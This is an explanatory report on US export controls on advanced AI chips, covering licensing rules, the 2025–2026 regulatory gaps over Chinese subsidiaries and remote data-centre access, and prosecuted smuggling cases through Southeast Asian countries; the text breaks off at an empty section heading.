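# AI chip smuggling through third countries and the limits of US export enforcement

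## What the chip controls restrict and who enforces them

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips, the data-centre processors that companies use to train and run large artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a US government licence to ship the most powerful of these chips there. Some still reach China without one, often through companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and other third countries. This is called diversion, which means moving a controlled item to an unauthorised destination, user or use. It differs from transshipment, which means sending goods through an intermediate country on the way to their final destination and is often legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules and licences and does much of the enforcement.

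The official case for the controls is mainly military. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and China wants such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a broader aim, which is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, both civilian and military. The difference matters for enforcement because a few hundred smuggled processors may be enough to defeat controls meant to keep chips out of weapons laboratories, while controls meant to hold down China's total supply can tolerate some leakage, as long as it is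 small compared with what China could otherwise buy or make.

During the comment period on the 2022 controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about the United States acting alone and meant to keep the controls as narrow as its security aims allowed.

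### How US law follows a chip abroad

The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the government to keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them and prohibit unlicensed shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Act also lets BIS change those rules without first publishing a proposal. When companies asked for more warning, BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

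An export is usually a shipment out of the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a reexport as a shipment of an item subject to the EAR "from one foreign country to another foreign country". An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country. All three can require a licence, and the requirement applies to the item regardless of who holds it. A trader in Kuala Lumpur who has never dealt with an American company can therefore break US law by selling a server to a buyer in Shenzhen. The rule on in-country transfers has also been enforced. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a January 2026 settlement with a European company whose Chinese subsidiary had passed semiconductor manufacturing items to a restricted factory within China.

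The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists what falls under US jurisdiction. It covers everything physically in the United States, including goods passing through, and every item of US origin "wherever located". That alone would miss a good deal, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but has them fabricated in Taiwan. Two further rules extend the reach to goods made abroad:

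- A foreign-made product falls under the EAR if controlled American components make up more than a set share of its value, generally 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few heavily restricted destinations. For some items any amount is enough.
- Under the foreign direct product rule, a product with no American parts at all can fall under the EAR if specified US technology or software produced it directly, or if it came from a plant whose major equipment was itself the product of such technology.

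The second rule is the main basis for US jurisdiction over AI chips, since the leading factories depend on American design software and machinery. Its version for advanced computing applies to shipments to any country. But an item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence for a particular buyer, and much of the argument over third countries has been about such sales.

### How the rules measure a chip

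The regulations do not name products. They set a limit on total processing performance (TPP), which a technical note to the control list defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic. The factor of 2 is there because engineers count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts.

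For Nvidia's H100, Glenn Lockwood's reference page *peak FLOPS* supplies the inputs. The chip has 528 tensor cores, the units that do matrix arithmetic. Each completes 512 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, and the clock runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. Multiplying the three gives about 494.7 trillion operations a second, so

TPP = 2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830

The controls score a chip by multiplying its processing speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers therefore gets the same score for both. The main threshold is 4,800, and the H100 scores more than three times that. A separate test of performance per square millimetre covers some smaller chips that score below 4,800.

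Nvidia advertises doubled speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which half the values are zero and the chip skips them. According to Lockwood's page, the chip does no extra arithmetic in that mode, and the regulation counts only the ordinary, dense rate. The distinction can change a chip's legal position. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a path to licensed sales in China for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 and so falls well under the TPP limit, but it would exceed it, at more than 31,000, if the sparse rate counted.

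### One lawful export, step by step

Suppose a California company wants to sell servers containing H100s to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. It first classifies the servers by finding their code on the control list. The chip alone falls under entry 3A090 and a computer containing it under 4A090, so building the chip into a server changes the code but does not remove the controls.

The company then looks up the destination. Sales to mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau need a licence. Since 19 November 2026, sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have also needed one, except for sales to qualifying customers that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is.

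The seller then has to check the customer and the intended use. It checks the buyer against the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties that cannot receive specified US items without a licence, and the Unverified List, which covers foreign firms whose legitimacy BIS has not been able to confirm. It also has to find out who owns the buyer, because a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company can face the same restrictions as its parent. Some of the most useful checks are simple, such as whether the buyer has any history in the business and whether its building has the power, cooling and floor space to run what it has ordered.

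If the sale needs a licence, the company applies to BIS for permission to send particular goods to named parties, and BIS often attaches conditions to the licence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend approving the application, denying it or returning it without action, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. Disagreements go to a dispute process, after which BIS records the final decision. GAO found that the other departments had no ready access to all the relevant information, which is spread across several classified and unclassified systems. Their officials also reported that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS said it had removed only conditions that were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

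Whether BIS approves an application depends heavily on the review policy for that item and destination. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal. Under case-by-case review, BIS considers the details of the sale and can require considerable paperwork. For an H200 sale to China, the January 2026 rule requires the applicant to certify, among other things, that American customers will face no delay, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US users, and that the recipient will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely over a network. An independent American laboratory must also test samples of each shipment before it leaves.

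After obtaining a licence, the seller files an electronic declaration in the Automated Export System, listing the goods, their value, the recipient and the licence. Customs officers can use the filing to choose cargo for inspection, but they are relying on the exporter's own description of what is in the boxes. The servers then travel to Malaysia.

BIS may also carry out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and that its owner uses it as declared. A pre-license check tests whether the buyer is genuine while the application is pending. In a post-shipment verification, an official visits the site after delivery and looks for the machines. A clean result confirms the servers' location only for the day of the visit. If the Malaysian firm sells them to a company in China a month later, that sale is a reexport, and the firm would need to seek a separate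 license. BIS's *What is a reexport?* warns sellers outside the United States of this obligation.

### Who does what

BIS has two main arms for export controls. In Export Administration, licensing officers review applications and other staff draft regulations. Export Enforcement employs analysts, as well as special agents with law-enforcement authority who investigate suspected violations. BIS also posts export control officers abroad, and each carries out end-use checks across a country or region. These officers have no police powers in the host country and generally need the consent of its government and of the company they visit.

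The Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations. Department of Homeland Security customs officers can search and detain cargo at the border, and the department's investigators work on smuggling cases, sometimes jointly with BIS agents. The Export Enforcement Coordination Center is supposed to coordinate the agencies. Chung (2025), a former US intelligence officer, argues in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* that the center's role has narrowed to keeping agencies from interfering with one another's cases, and that intelligence on smugglers reaches BIS through scattered emails, calls and briefing books. He proposes placing around ten intelligence specialists inside BIS, which he thinks would require no new law.

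Commerce has to promote American exports as well as restrict some of them, and Chung blames this dual role for stalling tougher measures. Other parts of the government can also take over drafting the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It also calls the chips "SI" chips, for super intelligence.

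The seller, rather than any of these bodies, does most of the daily screening. It classifies the goods, vets the customer and decides whether to apply for a licence. If it concludes that no licence is needed, usually no official examines the buyer before the goods leave.

### Violations, crimes and the problem of knowledge

A single shipment can lead to an administrative case, a criminal case, or both in parallel. BIS brings administrative cases, which can end in a fine or the loss of export privileges. For the basic violation, shipping without a required licence, BIS does not have to show that the company meant to break the law, and an honest mistake in classification can be enough. The Justice Department brings criminal cases, which can end in prison. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.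 In July 2025 a US supplier of chip-design software resolved both civil and criminal matters over exports to a Chinese entity on the Entity List.

When chips are diverted through a third country, the seller's liability depends largely on what it knew, even outside the criminal courts. A company that lawfully sells chips to a Malaysian customer has usually committed no violation if that customer secretly sends them on to China, unless the company knew this would happen. The EAR define "knowledge" broadly to include awareness of a high probability, which officials may infer when someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them.

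Violations are hard to prove because each firm in a chain of resellers may deal only with the next one, and the documents will name a plausible final user. Investigators therefore rely on circumstantial evidence, above all the "red flags" that BIS publishes as warning signs. In an August 2025 complaint, for example, prosecutors accuse the operators of ALX Solutions, a California company, of sending chips to China. According to Morrison Foerster, the company was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips in question. It allegedly listed freight forwarders, firms that arrange transport, as the final users and took payment from parties not listed as recipients. It had also failed an end-use check in Singapore. Any one of these facts might have an innocent explanation, and the prosecution's argument depends on all of them together.

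The newest rule depends even more on what the seller knows. Since November 2026, a seller anywhere has needed a licence if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,830 TPP each. Linked data centres are counted together, so a supplier shipping 400 chips to one site might have to know how much computing power the operator's other sites rent out and who ultimately owns the customers.

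## When a licence was needed for third countries, 2023 to November 2026

Until November 2026, a locally owned company in Malaysia could in practice buy H100s without a US licence. BIS says a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not, but for about a year some US officials believed it could. How much of the trade counts as smuggling depends partly on whether BIS or those officials were right. The table shows when a licence was needed to sell an H100 or a more powerful chip to a buyer in Malaysia. It also applies to buyers in Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

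| Period | Malaysian-owned buyer | Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Extra requirement if the buyer rents computing power to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 to 12 May 2025 | No | Yes | Generally no |
| 13 May 2025 to 30 May 2026 | On paper, but not enforced | Disputed | Generally no |
| 31 May to 18 November 2026 | On paper, but not enforced | Yes | Generally no |
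| From 19 November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, above 12,000,000 TPP |

### October 2023: the buyer's headquarters

The first chip controls, in October 2022, required licences for sales to China. A year later BIS announced wider controls covering more destinations, effective from 17 November 2023, and presented them as closing loopholes (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, 2023). Hawkins's Bloomberg report *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (2026) counts 45 countries under the 2023 restrictions, including China and most of the Middle East but not Malaysia or Singapore.

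BIS also began requiring a licence to supply any company, wherever it was located, if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. A Shenzhen firm could no longer avoid the controls by having its Singapore subsidiary place the order.

This left Chinese buyers two ways around the controls. They could buy through a local company with no visible Chinese parent, or rent computing power from a foreign data centre without owning a chip. The ownership test was also unclear in some cases. Lawyers asked in 2023 whether a company could have more than one "ultimate parent", a question that might decide the status of a joint venture between a Chinese and a Malaysian partner. BIS had still not settled it in 2026, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026)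 points out, and its guidance that year referred to "ultimate parent companies" without explaining the plural.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the decision not to enforce it

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but eased that requirement for favoured destinations. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, eighteen allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, faced almost no restriction, while most other countries faced caps on the number of chips they could receive. Those caps could rise if data-centre providers accepted strict security standards and reporting requirements. The rule also controlled the export of model weights, the numerical parameters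 that make up a trained AI model.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS promised to formally repeal and replace the rule. It did neither for eighteen months, although Hawkins reports that the administration twice drafted rules that would have resolved the confusion that followed.

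The Diffusion Rule remained law because an agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked GAO whether BIS should have reported its decision to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only begun the process of repeal, and that the announcement merely told the public how it would use its discretion over enforcement. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), issued on 12 May, GAO agreed that the repeal was unfinished but rejected the argument about discretion. It reasoned that an agency may decide which cases to pursue first, but that BIS had changed companies' rights and obligations by telling its staff to disregard the rule for every company it covered. GAO cited Commerce's own prediction that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".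 It concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which BIS had to submit to Congress before it could take effect.

The decision did not restart enforcement. Baker McKenzie told exporters working under the older rules that it left their position unchanged.

BIS issued three guidance documents alongside the May 2025 announcement, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One advised the industry on preventing diversion. Another dealt with chips used to train AI models and, by Reed Smith's account, stressed "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for an otherwise unrestricted sale if the seller knows of a forbidden use. The third concerned China's own advanced chips. None of this replaced the worldwide licence requirement. Ignoring the advice on diversion was not itself illegal, though prosecutors could later use the warnings as evidence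 of what a seller knew. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, calls the guidance less effective than the cancelled rule because it lacked binding restrictions.

### The subsidiary gap

The argument about Chinese subsidiaries depends on where BIS had put the 2023 ownership requirement. BIS first put it in section 744.23 of the regulations, which controls sales to particular users and for particular uses. In the Diffusion Rule, it moved the more powerful chips from that section to section 742.6, which controls sales by destination. This seemed harmless at the time, because Chinese subsidiaries did not need a separate clause if every foreign buyer needed a licence.

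BIS then stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule but left its text in place. Section 744.23 still did not cover the powerful chips, and the licence requirement for them in section 742.6 was part of the rule that BIS had told its staff to disregard. The less powerful controlled chips had stayed under section 744.23, as Baker McKenzie notes. If this did leave a gap, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence for a weaker chip but not for a Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation at the time.

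An anonymous memo dated 29 May 2026, titled "The floodgates have quietly opened", set out this reasoning and spread quickly through the government. Two days later, on a Sunday, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The agency said it had received questions about whether the ownership requirement still applied to these chips, and stated that it did.

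BIS interprets the May 2025 announcement as suspending only the new parts of the Diffusion Rule. The licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies dated from 2023, so it continued to apply after BIS moved it to another section. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) accepts this interpretation and advises companies to consider disclosing past violations. A BIS official told Hawkins that anyone who had shipped such chips without a licence, even before the Sunday notice, had broken the law.

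The opposing reading relies on what a seller could have known during that year. BIS had announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which contained the worldwide licence requirement for powerful chips. Most people in the trade understood that the older controls on 45 countries would continue, but BIS did not tell them whether shipments to Chinese-owned buyers in other countries still needed a licence. Some Trump officials and export-control practitioners concluded that these shipments were legal without one until 31 May 2026.

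Some evidence supports the Bureau of Industry and Security's version. Its January 2026 rule on H200 sales kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, which would have been pointless if they needed no licence. However, that passage only covers how officials should judge an application, and does not by itself require anyone to apply. Some companies acted as if the requirement was in force, and Hawkins mentions licence applications to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia.

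BIS's own documents also cause it some difficulty. In the May guidance, it cited section 742.6, as amended by the Diffusion Rule, as the legal basis for the requirement, but in the preamble to the November 2026 rule it said the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The two statements are compatible only if the ownership requirement counts as a 2023 rule that appeared in a 2025 paragraph. That is a reasonable account of what BIS intended, but a company reading the regulations and the press release together could easily have missed it. A court might have to decide the point. Prosecutors would find it hard to prove a wilful crime where officials disagreed about the law, although BIS could still seek a civil penalty without showing intent.

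Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips involved. Freifeld and Potkin (2026), reporting for Reuters, quote one unnamed chip industry source who put the number in the hundreds of thousands. They also quote Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, who thought Chinese companies had bought the chips "very likely at scale". Hawkins found it unclear whether any such sales had taken place. FDD points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, but the region was building data centres for many customers, and the orders alone do not show which were Chinese.

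Nvidia called the gap a "social media story". It said it could not have made these sales anyway, because BIS had separately imposed a licence requirement on it by letter. AMD, the other main American designer of AI chips, was under a similar restriction. But companies that build Nvidia and AMD chips into servers could have used the gap, and most of the hardware reaches customers in those servers. An Nvidia spokesperson said the company's partners had always acted as though no gap existed.

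The anonymous memo also alleged that BIS had confirmed the gap to a company in a written opinion in spring 2026. It offered no evidence, and the BIS official called the claim false. When asked whether BIS had confirmed the gap in any other written form, the official told Hawkins that the agency was reviewing its records.

BIS did not try to recover chips already delivered. It wrote in the May guidance that "bona fide operators" of data centres could go on using, storing, servicing and disposing of them "until further notice", but did not define the term. FDD treats the relief as a sign that illicit sales had occurred and wants Washington to revoke access to the chips. The relief is consistent with either reading of the law, since it would protect both data centres that had bought chips lawfully through the gap and those whose suppliers had broken the rules. In June, BIS said the guidance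 also covered servers and other products containing the powerful chips.

### The same problem at the chip factories

The Diffusion Rule had also supported a control on foundries, which make chips designed by other companies. The Chinese technology company Huawei had used an intermediary to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of Nvidia's chips. BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, which requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip falls under the strictest controls unless they can show otherwise, for instance by checking the company that designed the chip.

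But whether a controlled chip needs a licence depends on its destination and buyer. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren argued that the foundry rule had relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and lost much of its force when BIS stopped enforcing that requirement. A foundry might correctly treat a chip as controlled and still ship it to an unvetted intermediary in Singapore without a licence. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Hawkins much the same.

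BIS also denied that this gap existed. Kessler testified in July 2026 that a manufacturer supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls. On BIS's reading that is true, but only if the foundry knows that its customer is a front. The due diligence rule existed because TSMC had not discovered this in the Huawei case. Warren complained that Kessler would not confirm whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement. She also noticed that the June guidance did not discuss foundries, but that BIS had first uploaded it under a file name containing "fdd", the abbreviation for foundry due diligence, and later renamed the file.

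### Legal sales of H200s to China

While BIS was defending its controls on Chinese subsidiaries abroad, it was also allowing some sales to their parent companies. Since 15 January 2026, it has reviewed case by case applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to customers in China and Macau. It had previously presumed denial. To qualify, a chip must meet the 21,000 TPP limit and have a total memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not.

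Besides the supply guarantees and laboratory tests, the applicant must provide a list of remote users that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in China or seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the exporter must confirm that no banned user will gain access to the chips, even after the sale.

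The rule caps a chip's shipments to China and Macau at half its shipments to US users, so the cap rises with US sales. If US users had received 400,000 H200s, for example, the cap would be 200,000.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for shipments from any other country. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so the law firm Pillsbury concluded that they would have to enter the United States before going to China. That exposes them to a 25 percent import duty that President Trump imposed on 14 January, the day before the rule took effect. The duty covers chips of similar performance when the import does not help build up the American technology supply chain, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). FDD describes the arrangement as selling chips for a share of the revenue.

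Under the policy, a data-centre company in Shenzhen can apply for H200s with some hope of approval, while its subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. A Malaysian trader who ships H200s to Shenzhen without a licence breaks the law even if the buyer could have obtained them legally from an American exporter.

BIS expected 100 more licence applications a year under the policy. It estimated the added paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application, which seems very little for a filing that must cover American supply, foundry capacity, site security and a list of remote users. Neither BIS's rule nor FDD's brief of June 2026 gives the number of H200s delivered, so the effect on smuggling can still only be inferred.

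Legal supply should reduce demand for smuggled chips of the same kind, because a buyer with a licence gets a warranty and support and doesn't risk seizure. A civilian company that needs H200s may switch to legal ones if it can accept the price, the wait and the disclosure of its users, though a smuggled H200 may escape the 25 percent duty. The policy doesn't help companies that want Blackwells, or military buyers, who cannot lawfully receive either chip. FDD cites a *New York Times* report that the Chinese military had sought Nvidia chips both before and after the controls, for units working on nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and war games. Smuggling would then move towards the newest chips and the most sensitive users, where each diverted shipment does more damage to the controls. Legal sales also make smuggling harder to detect, since an H200 in a Chinese data centre is no longer in itself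 evidence of a violation.

### Five countries on the November 2026 list

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, ending the uncertainty over it. It is an interim final rule, so it applies immediately while the agency collects comments. It came amid controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of supplying Nvidia chips to Chinese users.

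Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept one important part of the repealed rule, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing.

The agency restored the older destination requirements and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exports, reexports and transfers within these countries all need a licence, so a Malaysian reseller needs one to pass advanced chips to another Malaysian company. Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. It has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia was added even though it has required its own permit for onward shipments of American AI chips since July 2025.

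BIS can now examine sales to locally owned buyers in these five countries before the chips leave. Under the 2023 rules, it would normally have seen a front company's order only if the seller had suspected a Chinese owner and applied for a licence. The change also gives BIS's licensing officers more work, because they have to review ordinary purchases as well as suspicious ones.

The exemption for American-owned buyers applies only if the exporter or other supplier reports the transaction. It spares large American cloud companies from applying for a licence each time they equip a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. It also gives smugglers a reason to present a buyer as American-owned. BIS would learn of such a sale from the report but could not block it by refusing a licence.

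Smugglers can also move their orders to countries outside the list, where no destination requirement applies. A locally owned company there can still buy without a licence unless the seller knows of a forbidden user or use. BIS can add the country to the list, but probably only after it notices the trade.

BIS narrowed the ways a foundry can overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is controlled. The change applies to chip designers in places that face a licence requirement, and according to Morrison Foerster it can also depend on where the designer's ultimate parent is headquartered. A designer in Singapore now faces closer scrutiny, and sending the finished chips there generally requires a licence. The change addresses part of Warren's objection but does not restore the worldwide requirement, so a front company elsewhere could still cause the problem she described if the foundry failed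 to discover that the company was Chinese-owned.

A separate rule on foreign affiliates is still suspended. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions on certain listed companies to their affiliates, but that November it suspended the change for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension to 10 January 2027. For advanced AI chips, the ownership requirement already covers affiliates with a Chinese ultimate parent, but it does not apply to the many other goods listed companies may want.

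### Renting chips from a foreign data centre

The rest of the November rule deals with Chinese companies that use chips abroad without buying them. BIS concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy H100s could therefore rent thousands of them in Malaysia. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such rentals, according to Asia Times.

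BIS acted without waiting for that bill to become law. Its rule requires a licence for knowingly supplying a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP, directly or through intermediaries. It does not treat each remote session as an export. Unlike the requirement for the five countries, it applies to data centres anywhere. BIS reviews applications case by case. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule and said that China had exploited such loopholes "for years".

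BIS gave two main reasons. Chinese companies could use rented chips to train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, much as they could use their own. BIS also considered control over remote use a "logical extension" of its existing licence requirement for selling the chips to these companies.

The threshold of about 758 H100s, or as many H200s, equals about 95 servers with eight chips each. A data centre with 5,000 H100s could rent up to that many to Chinese companies without exceeding the limit. The limit is based on processing performance rather than the number of chips, so it allows fewer chips if they are faster.

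BIS defines linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Counting them together prevents an operator from presenting one large cluster as several small ones. The rule may not stop a Chinese company from renting 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. Training a large model across such sites would be difficult, but serving a finished model to users would not be, because each site can answer requests independently.

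Commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products people see on social media and in online shops, do not need this licence. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese social media company could therefore rent far more than 758 H100s abroad to run its feed. It will be hard to confirm that the company uses the chips only for that, since the same hardware can train a language model overnight.

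The duty to apply can also arise after delivery. If a Malaysian operator bought chips for local customers and later wants to rent more than the threshold to Chinese customers, it needs a licence for the change of use, even if it took no part in the original export. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to companies that want more American chips. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so operators may challenge them.

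Enforcing this control will require different evidence from a smuggling case. An inspector who finds every server in place in Johor can confirm that nobody has shipped the hardware to China, but can't tell who is using it remotely from Shenzhen. To identify those users, BIS needs customer contracts, ownership records and usage logs, most of which the foreign operator holds.

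## How restricted chips reach China through a third country

There is more public information about smuggled hardware than about rented computing power, because US prosecutors have charged people with moving it and published much of their evidence. In the route prosecutors describe, a company that looks legitimate buys the chips, and someone supplies papers naming a false final user. The goods travel to a transit country under those papers or a false description. At some point workers hide what the boxes contain, and the goods go on to mainland China or Hong Kong.

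Some of these cases are further along than others. A criminal complaint is an agent's sworn statement and has to show only probable cause, while an indictment is a grand jury's accusation. A guilty plea establishes the guilt of the person who enters it, but not of anyone else charged. Prosecutors can describe only the schemes that investigators discovered, so smugglers as a whole may be more careful than the ones below.

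| Case | Goods | Transit countries | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa (Janford Realtor) | 400 A100s exported; ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 H200s stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Houston (Hao Global) | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | Singapore, Malaysia | Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
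| Houston (Gong and Yuan) | $30.3 million of equipment detained in New Jersey; 85 A100s detained separately | Canada; Taiwan for the 85 A100s | Both charged, November and December 2025 |
| Los Angeles (ALX Solutions) | Advanced AI chips, October 2022 to July 2025 | Singapore, where the company failed an end-use check | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Georgia (Thai buyers) | 750 servers priced at $170 million, never delivered | Thailand | Three people charged, March 2026 |
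| New York (Super Micro) | $2.5 billion of servers sold; at least $510 million of them allegedly sent to China | Taiwan and an unnamed Southeast Asian country | Three people charged, March 2026; Willy Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; Wally Liaw denies the charges |

### Buyers inside the United States

According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), prosecutors allege that four people used Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, as a front to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two of the four, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled the company, which never took part in a property deal despite its name. The scheme allegedly ran from September 2023 to November 2025. The group allegedly exported 400 A100s, a chip one generation older than the H100,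 between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, the first of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the second of 50 H200s. Prosecutors say the defendants received more than $3.89 million from China to pay for the scheme.

Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney in Tampa, asked why a local realty company was sending such chips to Malaysia and Thailand, according to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. The supplier was in the best position to ask that before the sale, but prosecutors have also charged the supplier, Brian Raymond, whose Alabama electronics company sold chips to Ho and others. Screening by the seller does not work if the seller is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege here. Whoever sold the chips to Raymond would have seen an order from an electronics company, which is hardly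 suspicious.

In the Houston case, the seller was a large manufacturer that prosecutors do not accuse of wrongdoing. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Wire China, citing court documents, identifies the seller as the computer maker Lenovo. It reports that another company, Fortune Global, wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and that two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order. The order was for 300 baseboards, circuit boards that hold eight chips each, with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s in all. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split it into three transactions, with 32 baseboards in the first shipment.

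The deposit was less than 3 percent of the price and matched a payment that had just come in from someone else. A bank could have seen both transfers without knowing what the money was for. Lenovo knew what it was selling but may not have known where the deposit came from. BIS had no reason to see the order, because a sale within the United States is not an export and needs no licence. A licence is required when the goods leave the country, and in this case the smuggler was responsible for applying for it.

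The Justice Department's figure of at least $160 million in the Houston case covers chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that Hsu and his company bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips and paid $53 million. It also reports that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth, less than a third of the total, reached China.

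### Certificates and the people who check them

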